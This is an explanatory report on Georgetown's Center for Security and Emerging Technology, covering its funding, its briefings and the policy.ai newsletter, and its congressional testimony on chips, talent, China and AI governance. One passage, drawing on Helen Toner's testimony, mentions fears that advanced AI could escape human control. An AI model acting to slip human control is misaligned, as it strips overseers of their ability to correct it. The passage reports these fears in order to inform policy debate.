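# How Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advises Congress: testimony, briefings and the policy.ai newsletter

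## What is CSET, and how does its research reach policymakers?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing, biotechnology and other new technologies affect security, and they write mainly for U.S. policymakers. Public testimony before Congress is a small part of the advice they give. The rest includes private meetings with officials and congressional staff, written comments to federal agencies, translations of foreign documents, temporary government postings for CSET staff and, until late 2025, a newsletter called policy.ai.

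### History, size and funding

CSET opened in January 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services. In a report on its first three years, CSET dates its public launch to February 2019 and puts its founding grant at $55 million. Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, and that July CSET announced Dewey Murdick as director. Helen Toner, who had worked on CSET's strategy since its founding, replaced him as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. By August 2026 her staff page, CSET's *Helen Toner*, listed her as Executive Director.

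The center had two employees in December 2018 and 53 full-time staff three years later. In its five-year report, CSET (2023) counted 63, and 37 Georgetown student interns. In an interview soon after she took over, excerpted in CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice in the AI safety debate*, Toner described a 50-person staff divided into four teams: analysis, where most of the researchers work; data; operations; and external affairs.

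Most of CSET's money has come from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It provided the seed funding and added $42 million in August 2021. CSET announced that this brought its total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the band above $100 million on the 2023 donor list. The next band, $1 million to $6 million, contains the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Newer gifts have been in that smaller range. In March 2026, CSET announced $2 million from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for a project that uses language models to map scientific research.

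Murdick argued in 2021 that long grants let researchers pursue the most important topics without committing to short-term project deliverables. But critics have questioned CSET's independence because of its reliance on a single donor.

### From a question to a report

CSET's researchers choose many of their own subjects. In 2019 they found little published work on what advanced computer chips meant for national security, so they spent the next several years studying chip supply chains and produced more than ten analyses by the end of 2021. Other projects check claims already in circulation. Also in 2019, people in Washington were citing $70 billion as China's annual spending on AI research and development. CSET's analysts checked the figure and concluded that it was probably ten times too high.

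CSET does some of its work on request. It says congressional offices asked its experts for advice on provisions of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 and of two successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defense policy. It says offices also asked for recommendations on the CHIPS for America Act, which dealt with domestic chip manufacturing, and on draft bills.

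Next, researchers gather evidence. A research lead guides each project "from ideation and initiation to publication and engagement", according to CSET's September 2026 job notice, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*. If a project depends on data, the lead works with the data scientists to plan the research and decide what data they need and how to manage the risks. By the end of 2021, the center held about 240 million scholarly documents and 55 million patents. Its staff had merged six databases of scientific articles, removed duplicates, matched different names for the same organization, and built a classifier to identify papers on AI. When no suitable data existed, they sometimes ran surveys, including one that asked AI professionals in industry how they felt about working with the Department of Defense.

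Much of the evidence on China exists only in Chinese, so CSET employs translators as well as analysts. People outside the center can also request professional translations. CSET publishes a translation only where copyright allows, so 192 of the 510 documents it had translated by the end of 2023 were public. These include China's 14th Five-Year Plan and Russia's national AI strategy. Each published translation comes with a synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology, which help when an official Chinese phrase has no settled English equivalent. For very large batches, the data team uses Google's machine translation and accepts rougher results.

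A project on the Chinese military shows how CSET's research reaches policymakers. CSET researchers assembled thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army and examined nearly 3,000 contract awards related to AI to find out whether the sellers were traditional state-owned contractors or newer vendors. They published the results in September 2025 as *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. The Wall Street Journal ran the report as an exclusive, and CSET researchers Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick wrote about the data in Foreign Policy. CSET also held a conference based partly on the findings, with Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, as keynote speaker. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the work also informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China. In early 2026 the researchers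 returned to the procurement records for a second report, on what the Chinese military was trying to buy.

Officials have little time to read long reports. In 2023 CSET began experimenting with blog posts and single-page versions of its reports so that it could respond faster. That year it produced more than 50 reports, more than 50 blog posts and commentaries, over 25 translations and four interactive data tools.

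### Hearings and the U.S.-China Commission

Testimony is the most visible way this research reaches Congress. A House or Senate committee or subcommittee calls a hearing on a subject within its jurisdiction. The majority party controls the agenda and invites most of the witnesses, while the minority normally chooses at least one. Either party can therefore invite a researcher from a nonpartisan center, and the choice of witness is a political decision about which expertise the members will hear.

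Before the hearing, the witness submits written testimony, which can run to many pages and include data, references and detailed recommendations, and the committee publishes it. In the House, witnesses from outside government must also disclose certain federal grants and contracts and certain payments from foreign governments. At the hearing, the witness speaks for about five minutes, enough to cover only a few points from the written testimony. Members of the two parties then take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each, and can send more in writing afterwards. Their questions often determine which part of the testimony gets attention, and a member may ask about something the witness did not raise.

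CSET's experts had received a dozen invitations to congressional hearings by the end of 2021. The center counted eight testimonies in 2023, and its calendar for that year lists five appearances before House and Senate panels, on subjects from AI innovation to North Korea's illicit income from information technology. Two more were before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is not a congressional committee.

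Congress created the U.S.-China Commission in 2000 to study the national security implications of the economic relationship between the two countries. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve commissioners, who are outside experts and former officials, not members of Congress. The commission holds public hearings much like a committee's, with written testimony, short opening remarks and questions, but it cannot draft or vote on legislation. Its main product is an annual report to Congress with recommendations, which lawmakers are free to ignore. Testimony to the commission is therefore one step further from affecting a bill than testimony to a committee, though the commissioners have more time for a single subject than most committees do.

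Toner testified to the commission in June 2019, five months after CSET opened. CSET researchers Ngor Luong and Jack Corrigan testified in February 2024 on the role of emerging technologies in U.S.-China competition. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the commission's annual report among the publications that cited CSET research that year.

A few appearances fit neither pattern. In December 2023, CSET China specialist Huey-Meei Chang joined one of the AI Insight Forums, closed sessions that Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues organized outside the committee system. She briefed the senators on China's AI research and pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match human abilities across most tasks).

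### Briefings and closed workshops

Briefings are far more common than testimony. In a briefing, researchers present findings to officials, members of Congress or their staff, usually in private, where the audience can ask questions it might avoid in public. CSET had held its 200th briefing for policymakers by May 2020, fifteen months after its launch. In 2023 it held more than 300, or about six a week.

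In the same report, CSET claimed over 600 "engagements with decision-makers" for 2023. Under that heading it listed the 300-plus briefings, eight testimonies and more than 300 media interviews or quotations. These add up to roughly the total, so about half of the engagements appear to have been with journalists. CSET's job notice *Director of Communications and Strategic Engagement* also groups briefings with media coverage, as "earned" channels distinct from the website and events that CSET controls. For 2024 the center reported only "hundreds of briefings" and included industry leaders in the audience, so that year's total is hard to compare with 2023's.

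By the end of 2021, the recipients included the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the State Department, intelligence officials and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls (limits on selling specified goods and technology abroad). In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, CSET researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on how disinformation campaigns could use language models. A 2024 report on China's use of medical AI and its collection of biological data led to briefings for the House select committee on China, the Senate homeland security committee and a State Department advisory board. In 2025, the biotechnology team briefed congressional staff and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

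Nearly all of this rests on CSET's own record, because private briefings leave no transcript. Mark Lewis, a former director of defense research and engineering at the Pentagon, recalled that people in Defense Department meetings frequently cited CSET's work on Chinese AI. His account is good evidence that the research reached the Pentagon, although CSET selected the quotation for its own report.

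CSET researchers also use closed workshops to collect participants' views, and publish a summary afterwards. In October 2021 CSET met with researchers from OpenAI and Stanford to discuss how language models might change disinformation, and a joint report followed. A July 2023 workshop with Google DeepMind covered the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. CSET and two other Georgetown centers ran invitation-only roundtables through 2024 on legal liability for AI, its use in government services and how governments hire AI specialists, and turned them into a four-part series.

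The most recent of these reports, *When AI Builds AI*, came from a workshop in the summer of 2025 on whether AI could automate AI research. The participants disagreed strongly, but the organizers recorded where they agreed, what the real disputes were and what data might settle them. When CSET published the report in January 2026, the subject was common among AI developers, but CSET judged it largely missing from policy debate.

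### Answers to requests for information

Federal agencies also seek advice publicly through requests for information, in which an agency publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may answer in writing. The Commerce Department issued one in October 2025 about a program to promote exports of American AI. According to Friedland's (2025) summary in policy.ai, the department asked what a full "tech stack" of AI products should contain and how companies should form the consortia that would sell it. Agencies read answers from companies and trade associations, among others, and have no duty to follow any of them.

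In three early responses, CSET advised the Department of Homeland Security on student visas, the Commerce Department on supply chain risks in the chip industry, and the White House science office and the National Science Foundation on the National AI Research Resource, a planned pool of computing power and data for researchers. The responses could be blunt, as in the title of the visa response, which warned that the proposed rule was likely to do national security more harm than good.

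CSET continued the practice under the second Trump administration. In 2025 its workforce team answered a request on high-skilled immigration, and John VerWey responded to a Commerce Department investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. This channel suits a research center because the agency has already said what it wants to know, and the answer goes into a public file that others can read and dispute.

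### Fellowships and details to government

Some of CSET's knowledge reaches government when its staff go to work there. In 2021, Murdick said this was one of the center's two main goals, alongside research that influences policy. By then CSET had employed 95 staff and 78 students, and 19 of them had gone on to public service. According to a recruitment notice on the website On Think Tanks, CSET's research fellows are generally less than ten years out of graduate school and are encouraged to enter public service when the fellowship ends.

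CSET has also run a congressional fellowship program. Tina Huang, who joined CSET as a research analyst in 2019 and studied the AI workforce, went through the program to work in the office of a member of Congress with a leading role on AI. A fellow in such an office helps the member decide what to do with research findings. Huang later said she saw legislation come out of her work there.

A detail temporarily places a university employee in a federal agency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows details of up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The employee can stay on the university's payroll while the agency covers some or all of the cost. Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer, joined CSET in 2019, wrote many of its early reports on chip supply chains and testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. By the end of 2021 he was on detail to the National Security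 Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow who works on AI and cybersecurity, also served on the council's staff.

### The policy.ai newsletter

The newsletter policy.ai gave readers who never attend a briefing a regular email digest of AI and security policy. Its starting date is unclear, and CSET's timeline of its first three years does not mention the launch. The newsletter was running by about December 2021, when Alex Friedland used it to cover the government's lawsuit over the chipmaker Nvidia's plan to buy the chip designer Arm. Friedland wrote it until late 2025.

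The newsletter once appeared every two weeks, and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, still described it as "bi-weekly" in autumn 2026. It seems to have become less frequent by 2023, when it had 15 editions. There were 11 in 2024, by which time CSET was calling it a monthly. In January 2023 the newsletter added a feature called the "Expert Take", in which CSET researchers commented on the main news of the day.

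| Year | Editions | Subscribers | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | over 11,000 | over 100,000 |
| 2024 | 11 | over 12,000 | over 100,000 |

Views per edition thus came to at least 6,700 in 2023 and 9,100 in 2024, so the newsletter does not seem to have lost its audience by publishing less often. Subscriber totals do not show how many of those readers worked in Congress or a federal agency.

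Friedland's last edition, of November 13, 2025, gives a fair idea of the format. He opened with OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. He explained that the nonprofit foundation would keep a stake of about 26 percent and the power to appoint and remove board members, and he asked whether it would ever use that power against the company's pursuit of profit. A government news section then covered the Pentagon's overhaul of weapons buying, the AI export program and nine new supercomputers for the Department of Energy's laboratories. On the export program, Friedland also reported industry complaints and a fix proposed by Dean Ball, who had drafted the original executive order as a White House staffer. He included the deadline for comments, which had not yet passed.

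The rest of the edition linked to translations of two draft Chinese safety standards covering data used for generative AI, and of guidelines on self-driving vehicles. It also listed four new CSET reports, VerWey's response on robotics, press articles quoting CSET staff and three technical papers from outside CSET. The edition had no Expert Take.

Christa Bennett, CSET's communications director, announced Friedland's departure and wrote that policy.ai would resume in 2026 after a holiday break. It had apparently not resumed by July 28, 2026, when the November edition was the newest in the online archive, which still had Friedland's name in its heading. CSET's Bluesky posts from December 2025 to early May 2026 announced reports, events and job openings but no new edition. In September 2026, the menu on CSET's website still listed the newsletter.

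## What have CSET witnesses told Congress about chips, talent and China?

Much of CSET's testimony has been about competition with China. Since 2020 its witnesses have urged the United States and its allies to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. They have also urged the United States to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to settle there, while warning that China uses students, researchers and business deals to acquire American technology. That warning is in tension with the call for more immigration, and the witnesses did not all address this in the same way.

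### Chips and the machines that make them

Saif Khan made the case on chips in a few paragraphs of his March 17 *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2021). Will Hunt, a CSET research analyst, gave members of the House Intelligence Committee a longer version on July 20 in his *Testimony before the Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research (STAR) Subcommittee* (2021).

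Neither man explained why AI needs advanced chips. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and a chip can do many of them at once. A more advanced chip fits more transistors into the same area and does more calculations with the same electricity. A developer with older chips can use more of them, but pays more for power and loses time moving data between them. So a country without advanced chips can still build AI, but it spends more and usually takes longer.

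Making such chips requires machines that very few companies can build. The most complex and expensive are photolithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to Hunt, the Netherlands and Japan led in these tools, while South Korea and Taiwan led in running the most advanced factories. The United States was strong in chip design, design software and other kinds of manufacturing equipment. China did well in assembly, packaging and raw materials and had plenty of low-end factories. But it had no leading-edge capacity, and it bought much of its equipment and software from the United States and its allies. Together those countries made more than 90 percent of the equipment for advanced chips, according to Matheny's *Testimony before the House Budget Committee* (2020). Catching up is slow because, as Khan noted, the work requires a lot of capital and know-how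 that engineers rarely write down.

Almost everything Hunt told the subcommittee about which countries lead in which areas came from a January 2021 CSET report. Khan co-wrote that report and also cited it in testimony, so the two testimonies amount to one body of evidence.

Khan argued that the United States could not secure its lead with unilateral trade controls, because chipmaking machines come from several countries. If only Washington stopped sales, a Chinese chipmaker could buy from Dutch or Japanese suppliers instead. He asked for the allies to tighten controls on this equipment together. Hunt wanted the allies to refuse export licenses, as a rule, for photolithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light and for the somewhat older argon fluoride immersion machines. He also wanted this rule to cover photomasks and photoresists (the stencils and light-sensitive coatings used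 in printing circuits) and software for building and running advanced factories. He asked the intelligence agencies to give priority to tracking the supply chain, so that the controls would stay up to date.

The allies still had not closed the gap four years later. In November 2025 a witness told a House committee that foreign companies were still selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). He singled out the Dutch company ASML, the largest supplier of immersion machines, which are the older type on Hunt's list. He called this the "worst of both worlds" because American firms were losing revenue while China kept advancing.

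Export controls do not help if the West loses its own supply of chips. In 2021 Taiwan made almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data, and a natural disaster or political crisis there could have interrupted production. Congress had already passed the CHIPS for America Act to support domestic factories but had not yet funded it. Hunt urged members to fund it first and then negotiate with China on limits on future subsidies. He also wanted money for research the act did not cover, including energy-efficient computing and better security features for AI chips.

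Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official who testified beside him, disagreed with much of this. She said export controls often backfire because they push other countries to build their own industries and shelter American companies from competition while cutting them off from customers (House Intelligence Committee, *Microelectronics*, 2021). She accepted that controls usually bring a short-term advantage but warned that "there is no finish line". She also urged "extreme caution" about subsidies. No member asked Hunt to respond to her on export controls, so he did not answer the most serious objection to that part of his testimony.

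Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut asked why taxpayers should spend $52 billion on chip subsidies when David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association had just said China might need ten years or more to become self-sufficient, and might never manage it. Himes said chip technology would be completely different by then, and compared the plan to spending money on buggy whips. Hunt replied that East Asian governments already paid large subsidies, which had helped concentrate production in their region. He said American subsidies would offset theirs and strengthen Washington's position in negotiations to reduce them. Himes asked why the United States could not take the matter to the World Trade Organization, as it does for other products.

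Hunt's reply addressed foreign subsidies but not how quickly the technology changes. Hunt also relied on an assessment by Isaacs's association, whose members stood to receive the money. Porter suggested that the committee look at how much free cash those companies already had and ask why they were not spending it in the United States.

Two weeks later, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, agreed with Hunt at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. He described himself as "a free-market guy" but supported subsidies for chip factories and stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. But according to the hearing record, *Beijing's Long Arm* (2023), he also said that China had spent well over $100 billion trying to match Taiwan, with mixed results, and was now concentrating on chips a couple of generations older. A smartphone might contain ten chips, only one of them leading-edge,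 he said, and most American military equipment also ran on older designs. Controls on the most advanced machines would leave much of the market for older chips open to China.

### Foreign scientists and engineers

On September 10, 2020, Matheny testified at a House Budget Committee hearing about AI and the workforce. The first of his four points was that AI was a general purpose technology that would change the labor market, as every major technology had since the Industrial Revolution, and that the country would adapt. This was more a judgment from history than a forecast, since he wanted more economic research on the likely effects.

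Matheny then told the committee that "imitating China is not a winning strategy." He argued that the United States led the world in AI because it attracted foreign scientists, had a competitive private sector and worked with strong allies. More than half of US-based computer scientists with a master's degree or PhD had come from abroad. He recommended more and faster routes to permanent residency for scientists and engineers, and said most research found that skilled immigration raised jobs and wages for Americans. He also proposed grants of cloud computing credits so that smaller businesses could afford to use AI.

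Third, he said the government should pay for work that companies tend to neglect, such as basic research, safety and testing, and should create a national test bed where developers could try out AI systems. Finally, he asked Congress to support domestic chip manufacturing and to work with allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Khan and Hunt argued for the same policy the following year.

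Khan told senators that foreign graduates of American science and engineering PhD programs "overwhelmingly remain in the United States". According to CSET's data, over 90 percent were still in the country one year after graduation and over 80 percent after five. One of the two CSET studies Khan cited used graduates' stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than where people are living five years later. Both studies came out in 2019 or 2020, so neither can show the effect of any later visa changes.

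A high stay rate is also hard to use as an argument for changing the law, because it means most graduates were already staying under the existing rules. Khan's case for reform depended more on his other claim, that outdated American restrictions were making rival countries more attractive. He noted that China's science and engineering workforce was growing much faster than America's.

Hunt applied the same reasoning to chip factories. About 40 percent of U.S. semiconductor workers were foreign-born, as were almost two-thirds of those graduating from the relevant graduate programs. The number of American-born students in those programs had not grown since 1990, while the number of foreign-born students had more than doubled. New factories would need experienced people sooner than universities could train them, so he proposed visas, capped at perhaps 1,000 a year, for skilled Taiwanese and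 South Koreans who had worked in the industry. For the longer term, he recommended fellowships for American graduate students.

Jackie Speier, who chaired the subcommittee, was more interested in how to produce "homegrown talent". Porter objected to setting American students against foreign ones. She said that over 80 percent of the foreign students who came had historically stayed, and that the country should be "the beacon for the best and brightest". Hunt agreed with Porter and gave Speier some practical suggestions, according to the House Intelligence Committee transcript. He said an American with a bachelor's degree in software could earn as much as someone with a master's in microelectronics, so he suggested a faster combined degree. He also recommended partnerships with companies, as in Taiwan, because very few American universities had chipmaking equipment for students to use.

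### China's acquisition of technology

Hunt's visa proposal left out Chinese nationals, the hardest case. He told the subcommittee that about 120,000 Chinese students were in American science and engineering programs and that thousands of Chinese nationals worked at American chip companies. This created a real possibility of technology transfer, the movement of know-how between countries by legal, illegal or in-between means. But Hunt described research espionage as "rare but damaging" and did not suggest excluding Chinese students. He wanted officials to use published Chinese sources when screening visa applicants. He also proposed a public-private organization that would train researchers, inform them about risks and let them consult the government without fear of punishment. He said government efforts at the time focused on federally funded projects, while companies paid for most chip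 research.

Matheny had not raised the problem, and Khan mentioned China's "vast technology transfer infrastructure" without proposing any new checks on researchers. Anna Puglisi, a CSET senior fellow and former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, made it her main subject. In *Testimony before the SSCI* (the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence) on August 4, 2021, Puglisi (2021) argued that the American system was looking for the wrong people. Counterintelligence traditionally concentrated on spies, military customers and illegal acts, but China also relied on "non-traditional collectors" (scientists, students and businesspeople who work on a technology and pass on what they learn). She said "we will fail" if the government tried to stop only illegal acts, intelligence officers or military technology.

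She gave three examples. In 2011 Mo Hailong, who ran a subsidiary of a Chinese seed company, and his accomplices dug up test seed from a field in Iowa. The same year, an employee of American Superconductor, which supplied software for wind turbines, took $15,000 to give the company's control software to its Chinese partner, Sinovel. Sinovel ended the partnership, American Superconductor's stock fell 40 percent in a day, and 500 of its 700 employees lost their jobs over the next two years. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, confidential grant proposals sent out for review ended up with researchers in China.

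These cases show real damage, but they do little to support Puglisi's central claim, which was about conduct that existing law does not cover. The first two were plain theft, and Mo went to prison. A CSET study that Puglisi had co-written is better evidence. It examined 642 projects in which science officials at Chinese embassies and consulates had looked for foreign technology on behalf of organizations in China, and more than half were in biotechnology or AI. She told senators that a Chinese organization would report a gap in its technology or knowledge, the request would go into a central database, and officials around the world would then look for someone who could fill the gap.

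Puglisi recommended that universities and laboratories report more of their foreign funding and set clear rules for researchers who join foreign talent programs, which recruit scientists to work for another country. In her spoken statement, she said those rules should apply to every country. She also wanted access to American research facilities to depend on whether China shared its scientific data.

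She was aware that such measures could lead to discrimination. She said there was "no room for xenophobia or ethnic profiling" and that most people of Chinese ethnicity had no part in this but were unfairly suspected because of it. "Closing our eyes" and "closing our doors" would both help China, the second because it would discredit the effort and deprive the United States of foreign-born scientists. But she also wrote that people who came from China, however well-meaning, were "to a greater or lesser extent beholden to China's system", which a reader could take as a reason to be wary of every Chinese student.

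Senator Roy Blunt of Missouri pressed Puglisi on the danger of shutting out young Chinese people who wanted to spend a couple of years in the United States, since "nothing creates more friends" for the country than time spent there. Puglisi replied that it was important to distinguish undergraduates from graduate students, and to identify the graduate students in fields of concern. She added that Americans could not understand the pressure on students whose families were still in China. Blunt said that Chinese students who never came would not understand the United States either, and that undergraduates in ordinary courses were not like researchers sending results back to a laboratory in China. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, had already said the answer could not be to keep talented people out, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee record. Pottinger wanted universities to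 give every Chinese student a second phone without Chinese apps, to protect them from monitoring by their government.

Puglisi returned to Congress on September 7, 2023, to discuss the Department of Energy's national laboratories. In *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, Puglisi (2023) said the laboratories attract China's attention because they cover everything from basic research to usable technology, and because their work reveals the government's priorities. She classified conferences, company purchases and university enrollment as legal methods of technology transfer, and hacking and breach of contract as illegal ones. A third group, which she called "extralegal", included professional associations, technology transfer forums and subsidized business parks for returning scientists.

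As evidence, she said China had some 2,000 centers for bringing in foreign technology, up from fewer than 300 in a 2010 study, and about 100,000 people collecting scientific information from open sources. The 2,000 figure came from unpublished CSET research, which outsiders could not easily check. The totals measure how much China invested in acquiring technology, not how much it obtained or how many visitors to the laboratories took part.

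Puglisi repeated her warning about eyes and doors almost word for word. She also criticized policies that allow cooperation with civilian partners and restrict it only with military ones, because China says it will use any technology it acquires for its military. That argument made a middle course harder, because if any civilian project might help the Chinese military, officials have little basis for the distinction she had drawn for Blunt between sensitive fields and the rest. Her recommendations were narrower. She again asked for reporting rules and for China to give as much access as it received, and she called the department's recent steps "a good first step".

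In her testimony, Puglisi cited several works by William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst and a former senior CIA officer, who wrote a 2013 book on Chinese industrial espionage with her and James Mulvenon. She cited his research with Huey-Meei Chang when she claimed that China's collectors of open scientific information were more professional than any other country's. Hannas testified on October 19, 2023, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on intellectual property theft, cybersecurity and AI, and appeared before the Senate Small Business Committee in July 2025.

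At the 2023 hearing, Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accused China of stealing American AI technology but also wanted an international agreement on privacy and security that would include China. Jerrold Nadler of New York said Asian American constituents had told him they were terrified by the rise in anti-Asian violence. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023), he praised the hearings for examining the threat "without demonizing" people in China or Asian Americans.

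### American companies in China

Sam Bresnick, a CSET research fellow, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in November 2024 about American technology companies that rely on China. CSET's annual report gives the date as November 29, but his written statement and the Senate Judiciary Committee's page, *Big Hacks & Big Tech* (2024), give November 19.

American companies gave Ukraine cybersecurity help, data and satellite communications after Russia invaded in 2022. The choice was fairly easy because few of them depended on Russia for sales, factories or research. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, Bresnick (2024) asked whether the same companies would help Taiwan in a conflict with China. A couple of them had recently earned about 20 percent of their global revenue in China, and some had more than 80 percent of their suppliers operating there. Beijing could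 discourage the companies from supporting American policy by threatening their sales, supplies or employees in China.

Bresnick's evidence came from a February 2024 CSET report that compared the companies' position in the two countries. The report shows how much pressure China could apply, but it cannot show how a company would behave in a war, and Bresnick acknowledged that the two situations differ significantly. He also noted that China had a reason to hold back, because it could lose millions of jobs and access to foreign research if the companies left.

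Bresnick recommended incentives for companies to move some production elsewhere and rules requiring them to disclose their dependence on foreign countries. He also wanted companies to prepare plans for a Taiwan crisis and share them with the government. He opposed a complete break with China, because "mutual interdependence can stabilize bilateral ties" and make conflict less likely.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had read the underlying report and found it "extremely alarming". He said 80 percent of Apple's suppliers were based in China. Bresnick corrected him, saying that 80 percent had at least one facility there. Hawley then asked whether companies this dependent on China could separate from it at all. According to Rev's unofficial transcript, *Senate Hearing on Cybersecurity Threats*, Bresnick answered that they could not fully do so at present, because without Chinese manufacturing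 "the electronics industry ceases to function essentially". New supply chains in other countries would take time to build.

This reason differs from the one in his written testimony and leads to a different policy. If a complete break is merely impractical, the objection to it weakens as companies build factories in India or Southeast Asia. But if trade makes war less likely, Congress should want some of that dependence to remain even after companies can manufacture elsewhere.

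## What have CSET witnesses told Congress about the risks and governance of AI?

CSET's testimony on China mostly treated AI as a field in which the United States had to stay ahead. From mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT, its witnesses also told Congress what might go wrong with AI and how the government should oversee the companies building it.

### Murdick and the hearings of 2023

Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, testified to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. The chairman, Frank Lucas, wanted to know how Congress could support AI in the national interest. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, thought regulation might be necessary but did not want the United States to lose its lead, according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and by then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization,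 sat on the same panel.

Murdick (2023) sorted AI policies by three goals: supporting innovation ("run faster"), limiting how authoritarian governments misuse AI ("tech protect"), and protecting users ("consumer safety"). His main point was that a policy aimed at one goal can damage another. Export controls on chips, for example, might discourage American companies from developing the most advanced ones, and he asked whether anyone knew if the controls had slowed China down. He was more guarded about controls than Khan and Hunt, who had argued for them two years earlier. He also warned that a blind race to innovate could put people at risk, because companies afraid of falling behind would neglect security. So he wanted the government to measure each policy's effects and adjust quickly, but said it had no comprehensive way to do this.

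For the short term, Murdick recommended collecting voluntary and mandatory reports of harm caused by AI. He wanted officials to examine the data and models behind high-stakes uses such as criminal sentencing, and to encourage outside auditors and "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses. He also recommended AI education from school onwards, so people would learn when to trust these systems and when to ignore them.

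His longer-term ideas were more tentative. Companies often release software without thorough testing and use license agreements to avoid responsibility for faults, and he thought both practices should change. He also described a possible new body that would check how agencies use and oversee AI, direct problems to the right office and fill gaps between existing regulators. He did not recommend whether to create it, because he first wanted answers about its cost, how long it would take to set up and how to stop large companies from capturing it.

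Murdick told the committee that China "isn't 10 feet tall" and that fear of it should not prevent oversight. He thought China's priorities were surveillance and military command, and that it did not appear to be prioritizing the deployment of large language models because the models might produce politically sensitive text. That judgment soon looked wrong, because by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a language model good enough to alarm policymakers in Washington.

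Murdick testified again on September 19, 2023, to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee whose members were more worried. Mitt Romney of Utah said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Romney listed ideas he had heard, including a new federal agency and a trial period for each new generation of AI before release. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who chaired the hearing, thought Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Jeff Alstott of RAND warned that without safeguards AI could eventually let one person cause a pandemic that killed millions. Murdick's three goals from June did not obviously cover this danger, which comes from neither an authoritarian government nor a faulty product.

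Huey-Meei Chang briefed senators on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the AI Insight Forum on December 6, 2023, which was devoted entirely to catastrophic risks. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) set aside one hour for the long-term risks of AI and another for possible solutions. Chang's written statement, *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (Hannas and Chang, 2023), covered reducing risk, long-term harm and the government's role in AI safety. It drew on her work with William Hannas monitoring threats from Chinese AI. If China is also trying to build AGI, American rules alone cannot remove the danger. China's pursuit of AGI would not strictly contradict Murdick's view of language models, because a country could pursue AGI without wanting chatbots in public use.

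### Toner on what the companies expect

On September 17, 2024, Helen Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, speaking for herself and not for CSET. She had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

Toner (2024) said that people in Washington often dismissed AGI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies considered it a serious goal. Many thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also believed it could be extremely dangerous, and some feared that humans would be unable to control it.

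Employees' forecasts are weak evidence, since their companies gain from high expectations, but Toner's case did not depend on when such systems would arrive. Companies were spending billions of dollars to build them, and nobody had an agreed way to measure how close they were or how dangerous each new model was. She called existing safety methods "bandaids". Competition for investors and staff also pushed companies to move quickly, so some let the launch date determine how much safety work they did. She said OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She gave no example in her written testimony, although only an insider could have supplied one.

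Toner was more willing than Murdick to recommend requirements. She wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information about training data, tests, risk management, internal use and real-world incidents. Murdick had wanted to encourage outside auditing, but Toner suggested requiring audits for some systems and letting a federal authority license auditors. She also asked for research on measuring AI, clearer liability for harm, and protection for employees who report dangers that existing whistleblower law does not cover. She said Congress should design stronger oversight in advance so that it could act quickly if AI systems improved quickly.

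She rejected the argument that any regulation would let China take the lead. China was already regulating its own AI industry and, in her view, was far from ready to overtake the United States.

### Can the government protect AI companies' secrets and still oversee them?

On May 7, 2025, Toner testified at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on trade secrets and AI. In her written testimony, she named two "critical" national security interests: protecting the secrets of leading American AI companies, and "understanding and monitoring the technology" they were building. She argued that the government could pursue both because they mostly concern different information.

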